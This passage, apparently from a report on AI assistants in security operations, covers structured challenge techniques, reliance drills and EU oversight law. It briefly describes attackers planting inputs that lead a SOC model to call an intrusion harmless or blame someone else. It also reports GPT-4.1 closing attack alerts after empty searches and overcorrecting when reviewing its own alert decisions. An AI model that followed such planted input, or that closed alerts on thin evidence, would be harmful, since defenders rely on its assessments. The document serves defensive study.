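Security teams can avoid trading false alarms for missed attacks by distinguishing real attacks from harmless activity more accurately. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarms deserve the same close analysis as real detections. If half of the 100 false alarms in the first example came from nightly backups, an exception for those backups would raise the share of alarms that were real attacks from 9 to 16 per cent without hiding any of the 9.5 attacks. The exception should cover only the backup server and its usual destination, because an attacker who learned that the team ignored every large transfer at night would know when to steal data.

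## Does structured challenge correct a model's assessment?

There is little evidence that the best-known forms of structured challenge make analysts more accurate. In the most direct experiment, intelligence analysts who used one of these methods did slightly worse than colleagues who used none, although the difference could have been due to chance. Challenging a model's assessment can still help if it leads someone to look for evidence the model didn't have. A second model that reads the same records as the first may only repeat its mistake.

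### Three techniques

A key assumptions check is the quickest form of structured challenge. The analyst writes down everything that must be true for her conclusion to hold, then asks how she knows each item and what would follow if it were false. If a model blames a hacker for a login under a contractor's name, one assumption is that the contractor did not log in himself, and nobody checked that in the Illinois case.

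In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the group's conclusion, whether or not she disagrees with it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official once had to present every argument against a candidate for sainthood.

The third technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), comes from Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book published by the CIA. Heuer thought that most analysts pick the likeliest explanation by intuition, look for evidence that fits it and stop when they find some. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* replaces this with eight steps:

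1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each, including things that ought to be there but aren't.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits every explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to choose between them.
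5. Try to disprove each explanation.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the judgment.

The third step matters most because evidence that fits every explanation can't help an analyst choose between them, however much of it she has. Heuer compares such evidence to a patient's high temperature, which shows that she is ill but not which illness she has. For example, on 3 October 1973, a CIA report passed on a Syrian officer's claim that Syria was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. A Syrian plan to attack Israel would have produced the same build-up, and Syria attacked three days later.

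Heuer also warns against ruling out deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. He suggests noting beside each item of evidence how easily someone could have faked it. An analyst who had done this with the Olympic Destroyer malware would have had a reason to examine the malware's header before relying on it as evidence.

### A pump failure with four explanations

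Suppose a pump fails at a water company, and the remote-access log shows a login from a foreign address a few days earlier. A language model given only the log suggests a foreign attack. The analyst considers four hypotheses: a foreign attacker damaged the pump, a travelling contractor logged in and damaged it by mistake, an insider sabotaged it, or the pump wore out and the login was unrelated.

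Analysts usually fill in an ACH table with pluses and minuses. Heuer also allows a more exact version, in which analysts estimate the probability of seeing each item of evidence if a given hypothesis were true. The figures here are invented.

| Evidence | Foreign attack | Contractor's mistake | Insider | Mechanical wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows a login from a foreign address | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
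| The contractor confirms by phone that he made it | 1% | 95% | 1% | 50% |
| An engineer finds a worn bearing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The foreign address is almost as likely if there was an attack as if a contractor made a mistake. If the analyst had considered these two explanations equally likely and ruled out all others, the address would lower the chance of an attack only to 49 per cent. The phone call would then lower it to about 1 per cent.

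To compare all four hypotheses, she also needs to know how often each occurs. Pumps usually fail because they wear out, so she might start with a 96 per cent chance of wear, 2 per cent for a contractor's mistake and 1 per cent each for an attack and an insider. Bayes' theorem then gives these results:

| What the analyst knows | Foreign attack | Contractor's mistake | Insider | Mechanical wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
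| Only that the pump failed | 1% | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| The foreign address | 12% | 25% | 1% | 62% |
| The address and the phone call | 0.2% | 43% | under 0.1% | 57% |
| All three items | under 0.1% | 8% | under 0.1% | 92% |

The address makes an attack 12 times as likely as before, so the model was right to mention it, but it also makes a contractor's mistake about 12 times as likely. The phone call nearly rules out an attack but doesn't explain why the pump broke. The contractor could have logged in harmlessly a few days before a worn bearing failed, so someone has to open the pump to find the cause.

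The least reliable figure in the first table is probably the 5 per cent chance of finding a foreign login if the pump simply wore out. That chance depends on how far back the analyst searches. If she searches a year of logs, the chance that some contractor has connected from abroad might be 50 per cent, and finding such a login would then raise the probability of an attack from 1 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

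### What Directive 203 asks for

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, requires US intelligence analysts to include much of this reasoning in their finished assessments. They must describe their sources and anything that affects the sources' credibility, including possible deception. They must also explain what makes a judgment uncertain, separate information from their own assumptions, and say what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives and name signs that would make each more or less likely.

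A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered reference whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. Readers can then see whether several statements rest on the same source.

In the pump case, before anyone phones the contractor, an assessment that followed these rules would describe mechanical wear as "likely" and a foreign attack as "very unlikely", the directive's term for a probability of 5 to 20 per cent. It would also state that the suspicion of an attack depends on one log entry and that a call to the contractor could change the judgment.

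The directive does not bind a water company, but *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) reports that experts at the conference agreed its underlying ideas also apply to private firms. They also observed that the directive describes good analysis but does not explain how to do it. The National Intelligence University notes that the directive never defined levels of confidence, so agencies use them inconsistently.

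A language model asked for an assessment that meets Directive 203 will write a paragraph on alternatives and another on confidence, whether or not the logs support them. Reviewers should start with the references, which are harder to fake because a reader can look them up.

### Does ACH make analysts more accurate?

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to use ACH, which those analysts had just learned on a training course. The others worked however they liked and took the training afterwards.

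The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers used these figures to calculate the correct probabilities and compared them with the analysts' answers.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
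| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Agreement with the correct ranking of the tribes (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with how useful each characteristic really was (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Analysts with ACH were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did especially well.

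With 25 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a small benefit from ACH. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on the average error ran from 2 points better to 11 points worse. The task also left out much of what Heuer designed the method for. The researchers supplied all the hypotheses and told the analysts to assume that the man's answers were truthful, so nobody had to think of an overlooked explanation or consider whether he was lying. The results therefore count most strongly against using ACH to weigh evidence, and are weaker evidence about whether it would remind someone to consider the contractor.

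The usual scoring rule may be part of the problem because it adds up only the evidence against a hypothesis. A hypothesis that four items strongly support and one strongly contradicts scores −2, so it ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction, which scores −1. Heuer himself called the count of minuses a rough ranking and told analysts to reach their own conclusion rather than take it from the table.

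ACH also has no step that makes analysts consider how common each explanation is. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that, among the same 50 analysts, those trained in ACH were less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population, and that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps. In the pump case, ignoring base rates would mean treating sabotage and a worn bearing as equally common.

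Other tests have mostly found no effect. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias in non-analysts but not in analysts. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), participants favoured evidence that pointed to innocence whether or not they used ACH, so there was no bias towards guilt for it to correct. Those who used ACH also seem to have applied it badly.

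A simple correction worked better in the tribe experiment. If someone gives four competing explanations probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100. Adjusting the analysts' answers this way, with some extra arithmetic where needed, reduced their average error from 23 points to 15. Part of that gain was mechanical, because the same adjustment reduced the error of random guesses from 33 points to 21. Still, a computer can make the adjustment instantly, and it would work just as well on probabilities from a language model.

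### Overcorrection, and the case for an audit trail

*Restructuring Structured Techniques in Intelligence Analysis* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) questions more broadly whether structured techniques improve analysis when nobody can reliably measure overcorrection, according to the University of Texas at Austin's summary. A technique that makes overconfident analysts more cautious may make others too cautious. The paper also suggests that splitting a judgment into dozens of small ratings may add random error, because each rating is another chance to be inconsistent.

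Mandel helped to write both this criticism and the two papers on the tribe experiment, and two of the three use the same 50 analysts, so they are not independent. But the agencies have produced little evidence that structured techniques work. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, found that the agencies strongly promoted these techniques but had made little effort to assess whether they improved analysis.

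Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning clearer and more defensible, even if any gain in accuracy is modest. He adds that the written record lets reviewers learn from mistakes. He seems right about the record, since outsiders struggled to work out who had assumed what in most of the cases described earlier. He also claims that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

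An organisation learns most from a record when someone later compares it with what happened. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for combining structured techniques with forecasting methods. A security team could do this by recording a probability for each explanation of an incident and scoring those probabilities once the investigation ends. Within a year, the team would have a rough idea of whether its tables helped.

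### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

A devil's advocate can be persuasive and still have little effect, because everyone knows she is playing a role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by changing only why someone made an argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment, about how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed with her. In some groups, a fourth person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both versions.

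Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. A devil's advocate seemed to prompt them mainly to think of reasons why they had been right. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, later measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned argument, one whose opinion contradicted it and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three.

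In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think, even when the challenger is wrong. A team that already includes someone who doubts the model's verdict should therefore hear from that person before it appoints a devil's advocate.

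Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. Because every group used some form of organised dissent, the experiment can't show how either method compares with ordinary discussion.

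Intelligence managers also had practical objections. After the surprise of the 1973 war, the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted an automatic challenge to every consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) recounts that Colby's staff spent most of a year on a proposal based on interviews with senior officials. Some officials argued that role-playing pushes the advocate towards increasingly extreme positions. Others pointed to tight deadlines, or asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion that its author might not believe. Colby's staff observed in the proposal that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real impact. The agencies did not adopt a formal system at the time.

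### When a model fills in the table

A language model could remove the most obvious obstacle to ACH, which is the time it takes. It can list ten explanations for a pump failure and fill in a table within a minute. Heuer noted that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so a model's list may be useful even if its conclusion is not. For example, a model's suggestion that a contractor was travelling is useful provided somebody then checks whether it is true.

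The model's estimates deserve less trust. The model has no records of how often this company's contractors work abroad, so a figure such as 5 per cent may have no basis. It may also write the table to fit a verdict it has already given. Asking for the table in a new conversation, without mentioning the verdict, at least prevents the second problem.

Analysts can also count the same fact several times in a long table. ACH encourages them to consider each row separately, which makes it easy to overlook connections between rows. A model with only the remote-access log might enter the foreign address, the country's reputation for hacking and the unusual location for that user as three items, although all of them describe one login. In the pump example, the address is 18 times as likely in an attack as with ordinary wear. Counting it once leaves an attack about a fifth as likely as wear, but multiplying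 by 18 for each of the three items makes an attack appear about 61 times as likely as wear.

Missing evidence is another weak point. When analysts don't see something they would expect, Heuer tells them to ask whether it did not happen, someone hid it, or nobody looked in the right place. GPT-4.1 did not distinguish between these possibilities when it closed attack alerts after empty searches. A table should therefore have separate entries for "searched and found nothing" and "did not search", and each empty result should show which systems and hours the search covered.

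The analyst should probably write down her own explanations before she reads the model's. If she starts with the model's finished table, she may argue about individual cells without noticing that an explanation is missing. No experiment seems to have tested this order with ACH in a security team, but writing the explanations first takes only a couple of minutes.

### When a model plays the advocate

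In an early experiment, Chiang and colleagues (2024) added a devil's advocate run by a language model to groups making decisions with an AI system's recommendation. The advocate argued against the recommendation in some versions and against the group's majority in others. They found evidence that challenging the recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. Having an advocate usually did not make the work feel much harder, and participants rated it more highly when it could reply to them. The researchers wrote only that the approach had potential, and the groups were not investigating cyber attacks.

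Nemeth's findings give some reason to doubt that the benefit would last. Analysts can easily tell that a model told to disagree is playing a role, and they may soon stop reading its objections if it objects to every verdict. On the other hand, fatigue and fear of annoying a superior can discourage a human dissenter but don't affect a model. Nobody appears to have compared a language model with a sincere human dissenter in a SOC.

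An advocate that argues equally well against right and wrong verdicts doesn't help the analyst tell them apart. If most verdicts are right, it may talk her out of more right ones than wrong ones, yet look successful if only the corrections are counted. Chang and colleagues worry about this kind of overcorrection, and GPT-4.1 showed it when reviewing its own alert decisions.

Tsegai and colleagues got much better results with separate agents that challenged and judged each decision. But their system also required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and that rule alone should reduce missed attacks. Researchers would have to keep the rule and remove the challenger to find out what the argument between agents contributes.

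Objections are most useful to an analyst when they are specific enough to check. She can confirm or rule out "The username belongs to a contractor, and nobody has asked where he was" within minutes. "The attacker may have used a false flag" is less useful because it applies to almost any incident.

### A challenger with the same sources

Two models can agree because they are both right, or because they both relied on the same mistake. If both have seen only the log, the second may question how the first interpreted the address, but nothing in the log shows that the contractor was on holiday. In attribution, both models may have learned from the same public reports. Using models from different companies probably helps with some mistakes, but it won't help with those that come from a shared source.

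Suppose a model gets ten out of 100 assessments wrong, and a second model, the challenger, usually catches 80 per cent of its mistakes. The team would expect two mistakes to remain. But if five of the ten came from a report or log that both models treat as reliable, the challenger would miss all five, as well as one of the others. Six mistakes would remain, and all six would have passed review.

Giving a challenger different evidence therefore matters more than giving it a different personality. The team can give it the maintenance records and raw logs instead of the first model's summary, and withhold the first model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* offers some support for this. Models that checked an analyser's claims one by one against the program's code caught many false assurances they had accepted without this check, because the analyser's notes could not alter the code.

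The team can also ask the model which single check would best distinguish an attack from a particular innocent explanation. For a contractor's mistake, that check is phoning the contractor, because the two estimates in the first pump table differ most in the row for the phone call. The model can identify the check, but a person has to make the call, preferably using a number from the company's own records, since an intruder who controls the contractor's email could supply a false one.

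Most alerts don't justify even this much work. An analyst with ten minutes can ask what assumptions the verdict rests on and make one check. A full table makes sense when the company is about to shut down a plant or publicly blame a foreign government. Some of the officials who opposed a permanent devil's advocate in 1974 still thought a challenge might be worthwhile where the consequences would be very serious if the minority view proved right.

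## What can red teams and drills reveal about overreliance?

A red team or drill can show whether analysts rely too much on a model only if it tests the people and the model together, on cases whose answers the organisers know. Most exercises don't do this. Airports come closest, because they project images of fake bombs and guns into X-rays of real bags and record who notices. Their experience suggests that tests like these are informative, but a useful score takes far more of them than a security team might expect. No published cyber exercise appears to have measured overreliance on AI this way.

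### Three activities called red teaming

Some red teams argue against a judgment, as a devil's advocate does. Others try to break into an organisation's network, and still others look for inputs that make an AI system fail. All three are useful, but none measures overreliance by itself.

If hired attackers get into the water company's network unnoticed, the break-in shows a weakness in the defences but not whether reliance on AI caused it. The assistant may have called an alert harmless and the analyst may have believed the assistant, or the sensors may never have raised an alert, or nobody may have opened it. A team that argues against a finished assessment has a similar difficulty, because it may not know which sentences came from a model.

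Testing the model alone doesn't show how analysts will use its output. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. These figures would help an editor choose a tool, but they don't show whether a reviewer who read the best tool's report would look for the other 29 errors or assume there were none. The instructions for classifying AI incidents in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise exclude cases in which a system made an error but nobody relied on it too much.

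### Planting errors in ordinary work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing users and AI systems together through reliance drills. Organisers deliberately put mistakes into an AI system's advice, and users pass if they notice and reject them.

In a SOC, the organisers could add invented alerts to the queue, each with matching log records and a wrong assessment in the assistant's usual format. Some assessments should be false alarms, such as a backup job labelled as data theft, and others false all-clears, such as an intruder's command described as a maintenance script. A few should leave out an important login, since people may find omissions as hard to notice as Litvak's AI systems did. The organisers should also track how often analysts reject correct assessments, because those rejections also affect the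 joint error rate.

The planted errors must be believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that an AI system might make by misreading a task or generalising too far, rather than obvious mistakes. But it put different kinds of error into different tasks, so its results couldn't show which kind people miss most. A SOC could avoid this problem by planting each kind of error in several kinds of alert.

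The organisers should record which evidence the analyst opened as well as her verdict, because the same verdict can have different causes:

| | She rejects the wrong assessment | She accepts the wrong assessment |
|---|---|---|
| She opened the relevant log | She checked and caught the error | She checked but misread the evidence |
| She didn't open it | She knew the network, guessed, or spotted the test | She relied on the assessment without checking |

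An analyst who misreads a log needs training or a clearer log, and telling her to check more won't help.

Even accepting an assessment without checking it doesn't prove overreliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. The analyst might have missed the attack anyway. To find out, the organisers could randomly give some analysts the same alert without an assessment. If eight in ten spot the intrusion unaided and only five in ten spot it after a false all-clear, the assessment has lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. Siddique's *s* is then 5/8, or about 0.63, so analysts who see the false all-clear find this intrusion less than two-thirds as often as those working unaided.

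*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why the unaided group matters. It examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, including 76 that the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them more accurate where the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain where it was wrong. The paper calls this overreliance, but the lack of a gain doesn't necessarily mean the advice harmed people. Under Hunter and colleagues' definition, the result would count as overreliance only if people's accuracy fell below what they achieved alone.

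Drills can also do damage. If the organisers changed the assistant's answer on a real alert, an analyst might dismiss a real intrusion, so an invented alert is safer. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting a mistake in perhaps one in a thousand emails that an AI assistant drafts for doctors, and blocking those emails from being sent. For military threat analysis, they rule out live drills and recommend a separate training environment. Drills with false alarms that could lead someone to stop a pump also belong in a training environment.

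After a drill, the organisers should tell the analyst what they planted, show her the record that would have exposed it, and remind her how often the assistant is right. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect and reject good advice, or avoid the drills by using AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. They report no trial of their own, but they outline one that a SOC could copy. It would involve about 150 medical students and compare people working without AI, with AI, and with AI plus one or two drills.

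### Fake bombs in real bags

The airport system, threat image projection (TIP), inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it. Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

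Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. For screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP, the odds of finding a smuggled item were nearly 50 per cent higher. But screeners found 79 per cent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected ones. TIP is therefore better for identifying good screeners than for predicting how many real prohibited items they would find.

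It's harder to tell whether the planted images make screeners better. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate growing skill from growing familiarity with the images. Laboratory evidence is more direct. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and earlier attempts to prevent this by filming participants or making them wait before answering had failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to look for rare letters among similar ones, and planted extra targets followed by feedback. In one experiment, the students' detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant change in false alarms. An eye tracker showed that they more often looked at the target, but they didn't become significantly better at recognising it once they had.

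In another of these experiments, students searched for two letters, but some were shown planted examples of only one. Those students didn't get better at detecting the other. If the same holds in a SOC, practice with mislabelled backups won't help analysts notice a missing login. Becker and colleagues also planted targets in 50 of every 200 trials, and concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common. A drill that plants one error in a hundred alerts would probably improve vigilance less, even if it measures overreliance well.

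People may also recognise the tests. Screeners say they sometimes detect a projected weapon because it looks artificial, such as when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 such images to 83 screeners, and about one image in six had a visible flaw. They estimated that removing the badly aligned items would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent, so artificiality inflated the scores a little. The effect could be larger in a SOC if a person writes the false assessments in a style unlike the model's. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing the model to produce the mistake, which should make the style match.

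Two other weaknesses of TIP could carry over to drills with AI. Buser and colleagues couldn't get a usable count of false alarms from the airport's system, so a screener who suspected every bag would have scored perfectly. They also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe after seeing a message that no threat image was projected. An analyst who reports a strange answer and learns that it wasn't a test might similarly relax, even though she has found a real mistake.

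### What thirty planted errors can show

Suppose an analyst catches all of 30 planted errors. If her true miss rate is *m*, and each error gives her an independent chance of failing, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − m)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 9.5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, she could still be missing almost one error in ten. The limit falls slowly as the test gets longer:

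| Planted errors, all caught | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If only 15 of the 30 errors were false all-clears, the kind that hide attacks, she could get a perfect score and still miss up to 18 per cent of such errors in the long run.

If ten analysts each catch 30 different errors, the team has caught 300, which puts an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its average miss rate. One analyst could still be much weaker than the others, because the average would also be 1 per cent if that analyst missed 10 per cent of errors and the other nine missed none.

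Comparing individuals takes longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the study's data, scores with a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 projected items per screener in a half-year. The study recommends a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, and that took 214 items. In the last half-year, when most screeners did well and their scores therefore differed less, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 items, more than any screener had seen.

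An analyst who handles 48 alerts a shift, one in a hundred of which contains a planted error, would need about 63 shifts to see 30 errors and about 446 shifts, or two working years, to see 214. Analysts may differ from one another more than screeners do, in which case fewer errors would be enough. Even so, the assistant would probably change several times before anyone had a fair individual score. Drills are better suited to questions about the whole team, such as whether a new screen layout helps, but these also require many planted errors. To reliably detect a fall in the miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent, a team would need about 200 planted errors before the change and 200 after it.

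### When an attacker writes what the model reads

A SOC assistant reads emails, documents, logs and public threat reports, some of which an attacker may have written. The attacker can plant material that leads the model to describe an intrusion as harmless or attribute it to someone else. Whoever forged the header in Olympic Destroyer was trying to fool human investigators, but attackers have the same motive to fool software that investigators trust.

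Exercises should include manipulated inputs, run in an isolated copy of the system, and should score the model and the analyst separately. Suppose the organisers run 50 such cases with each of two models. The first model is misled in 20 cases, and analysts catch 15 of those mistakes, leaving five undetected. The second is misled in only ten, but its answers are so persuasive that analysts catch just two, leaving eight undetected. The second model would score better if tested alone, but the first leads to fewer undetected mistakes when analysts use it.

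Randomly planted errors don't test how analysts handle a deliberate attacker, who will look for cases in which the model fails and the analyst has trouble checking its output. The analyst's best protection is a source the attacker couldn't have altered, perhaps a record from a separate system or a phone call to the plant. The exercise should record whether the analyst used one.

### Working without the tool

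The assistant will sometimes be unavailable. For example, a water company that cuts its outside connections during an attack may also cut off an assistant that runs in a distant data centre. The acting head of CISA said in June 2026 that major disruptions to critical infrastructure are inevitable, and Geller (2026) reports that US strategy has shifted from prevention towards resilience.

In a drill, analysts could assess an incident from the raw logs, without the AI assistant, while operators ran the pumps by hand. Two teams could each handle the same two similar incidents, one with the assistant and one without, with each team handling a different incident unaided. The organisers would then compare the teams' verdicts and how long they took.

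A drill without AI measures what the company would lose in an AI outage, and repeating it every year may show whether skills are fading. A team that does much worse without AI isn't necessarily overreliant. The German soldiers who found more facts with an AI search tool, for example, were right to use it.

The harder exercise leaves the assistant running while its answers get worse, and the team has to decide when to stop using it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, notes that a model of an industrial process can drift over time, which is one realistic cause of such a decline. For example, a tool that learned how an old pump behaved might treat dangerous pressure as normal after engineers replace the pump.

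Large exercises already rehearse much of the rest. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, a North American grid security exercise, in November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* describes a scenario that included a sporting event, drones and military threats. After an earlier GridEx, a report recommended that the industry look at ways to keep the grid running with minimal data and manual methods. In the financial sector's Quantum Dawn VIII, the hardest element was a cut undersea cable, according to SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026). AI has begun to appear in exercises too, and *Inside Locked Shields 2026*, a page by the software vendor Dynatrace, describes experiments with it at a NATO-linked cyber defence exercise in March 2026.

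None of the organisers of these exercises appears to have published a count of how often participants accepted a wrong AI assessment. The GridEx organisers plan another exercise in 2027 and could add a few false assessments to the scenario at little extra cost.

### Who acts on the result?

Reviewing the planted alerts is a small part of the work in a planted-error test. If one alert in a hundred is planted and each takes ten minutes to review, they take up about five minutes a shift. Someone also has to invent believable incidents, keep their records consistent across several systems and make sure nobody later mistakes them for real ones. A utility with a single IT person can't secretly test that person without outside help. GridEx is a precedent for sharing the work, since MRO's *GridEx VIII new tools more players and options for every sized utility* describes materials for utilities without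 enough staff to run a large exercise.

Analysts who know about the drills will probably check the AI's assessments more often. The extra checking is welcome while the drills continue, but the scores may not reflect ordinary work. If the team's records show that analysts open the raw logs for 90 per cent of planted alerts but only 40 per cent of similar real ones, they are recognising the tests.

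Penalties can distort the results further. The European Union requires extra training for airport screeners who score too low on TIP, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. An analyst who fears a penalty can protect herself by rejecting every doubtful assessment. She would then accept fewer errors but create many needless investigations for her colleagues. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a simple warning. They suggest changing the procedure or, in an extreme case, removing the AI if many people fail the same drill.

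A red team usually can't order such changes, and managers may decline to act on its findings, as the intelligence agencies declined to adopt formal devil's advocacy in the 1970s. Before the drill, the company should decide which results will lead to which changes and who will order them. It might agree, for example, that if analysts accept more than one in five false all-clears about the pump controls, the operations director will require someone to read the raw logs before closing any alert about those controls.

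## Is human sign-off enough, and what makes it work better?

Human sign-off on a model's assessment does little good by itself. Reviewers catch more mistakes when they reach their own verdict first, can check the model's claims easily, and are held accountable for accuracy rather than speed. However, most of the experiments behind these findings tested students or online participants, not security analysts. The law is of limited help because the European Union's rules on human oversight exclude most of the tools that a security operations centre uses.

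### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop or sell "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

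Making people aware that an automated aid can be wrong is a limited safeguard. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested training about automation bias in a similar task. The training reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid didn't flag), so a provider that relied on warnings might do little about the alerts that nobody investigates.

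Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act, which singles out automation bias by name, divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the bias's causes. The provider of a security assistant can change its screen layout but can't give an analyst more time for each alert. The deployer, the organisation using the system, controls her workload. Under the Act, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the provider must enable them to be aware of automation bias.

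The Act's strictest form of review applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act does not require two people to confirm an AI system's advice to shut down a waterworks.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed its start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it starts on 2 August 2028. If a system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, vendors can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly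 change its design.

### Does a threat-assessment tool count as high-risk?

The EU AI Act usually does not class AI that assesses cyber threats as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI used as a "safety component" in running road traffic, digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a component intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as a safety component. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties.

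The Commission's draft guidelines take the same approach. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists six safety functions in the draft, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. The draft excludes tools that only inform people or improve efficiency, and tools used solely for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk. It does not treat a system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic and alerts security staff as high-risk, at least when the system operates independently of the operational technology (OT) that controls the grid. Two other examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on, for example, shutdown procedures, but a very similar system is exempt if its purpose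 is to let an operator check the anomalies, even though operators normally make shutdown decisions too.

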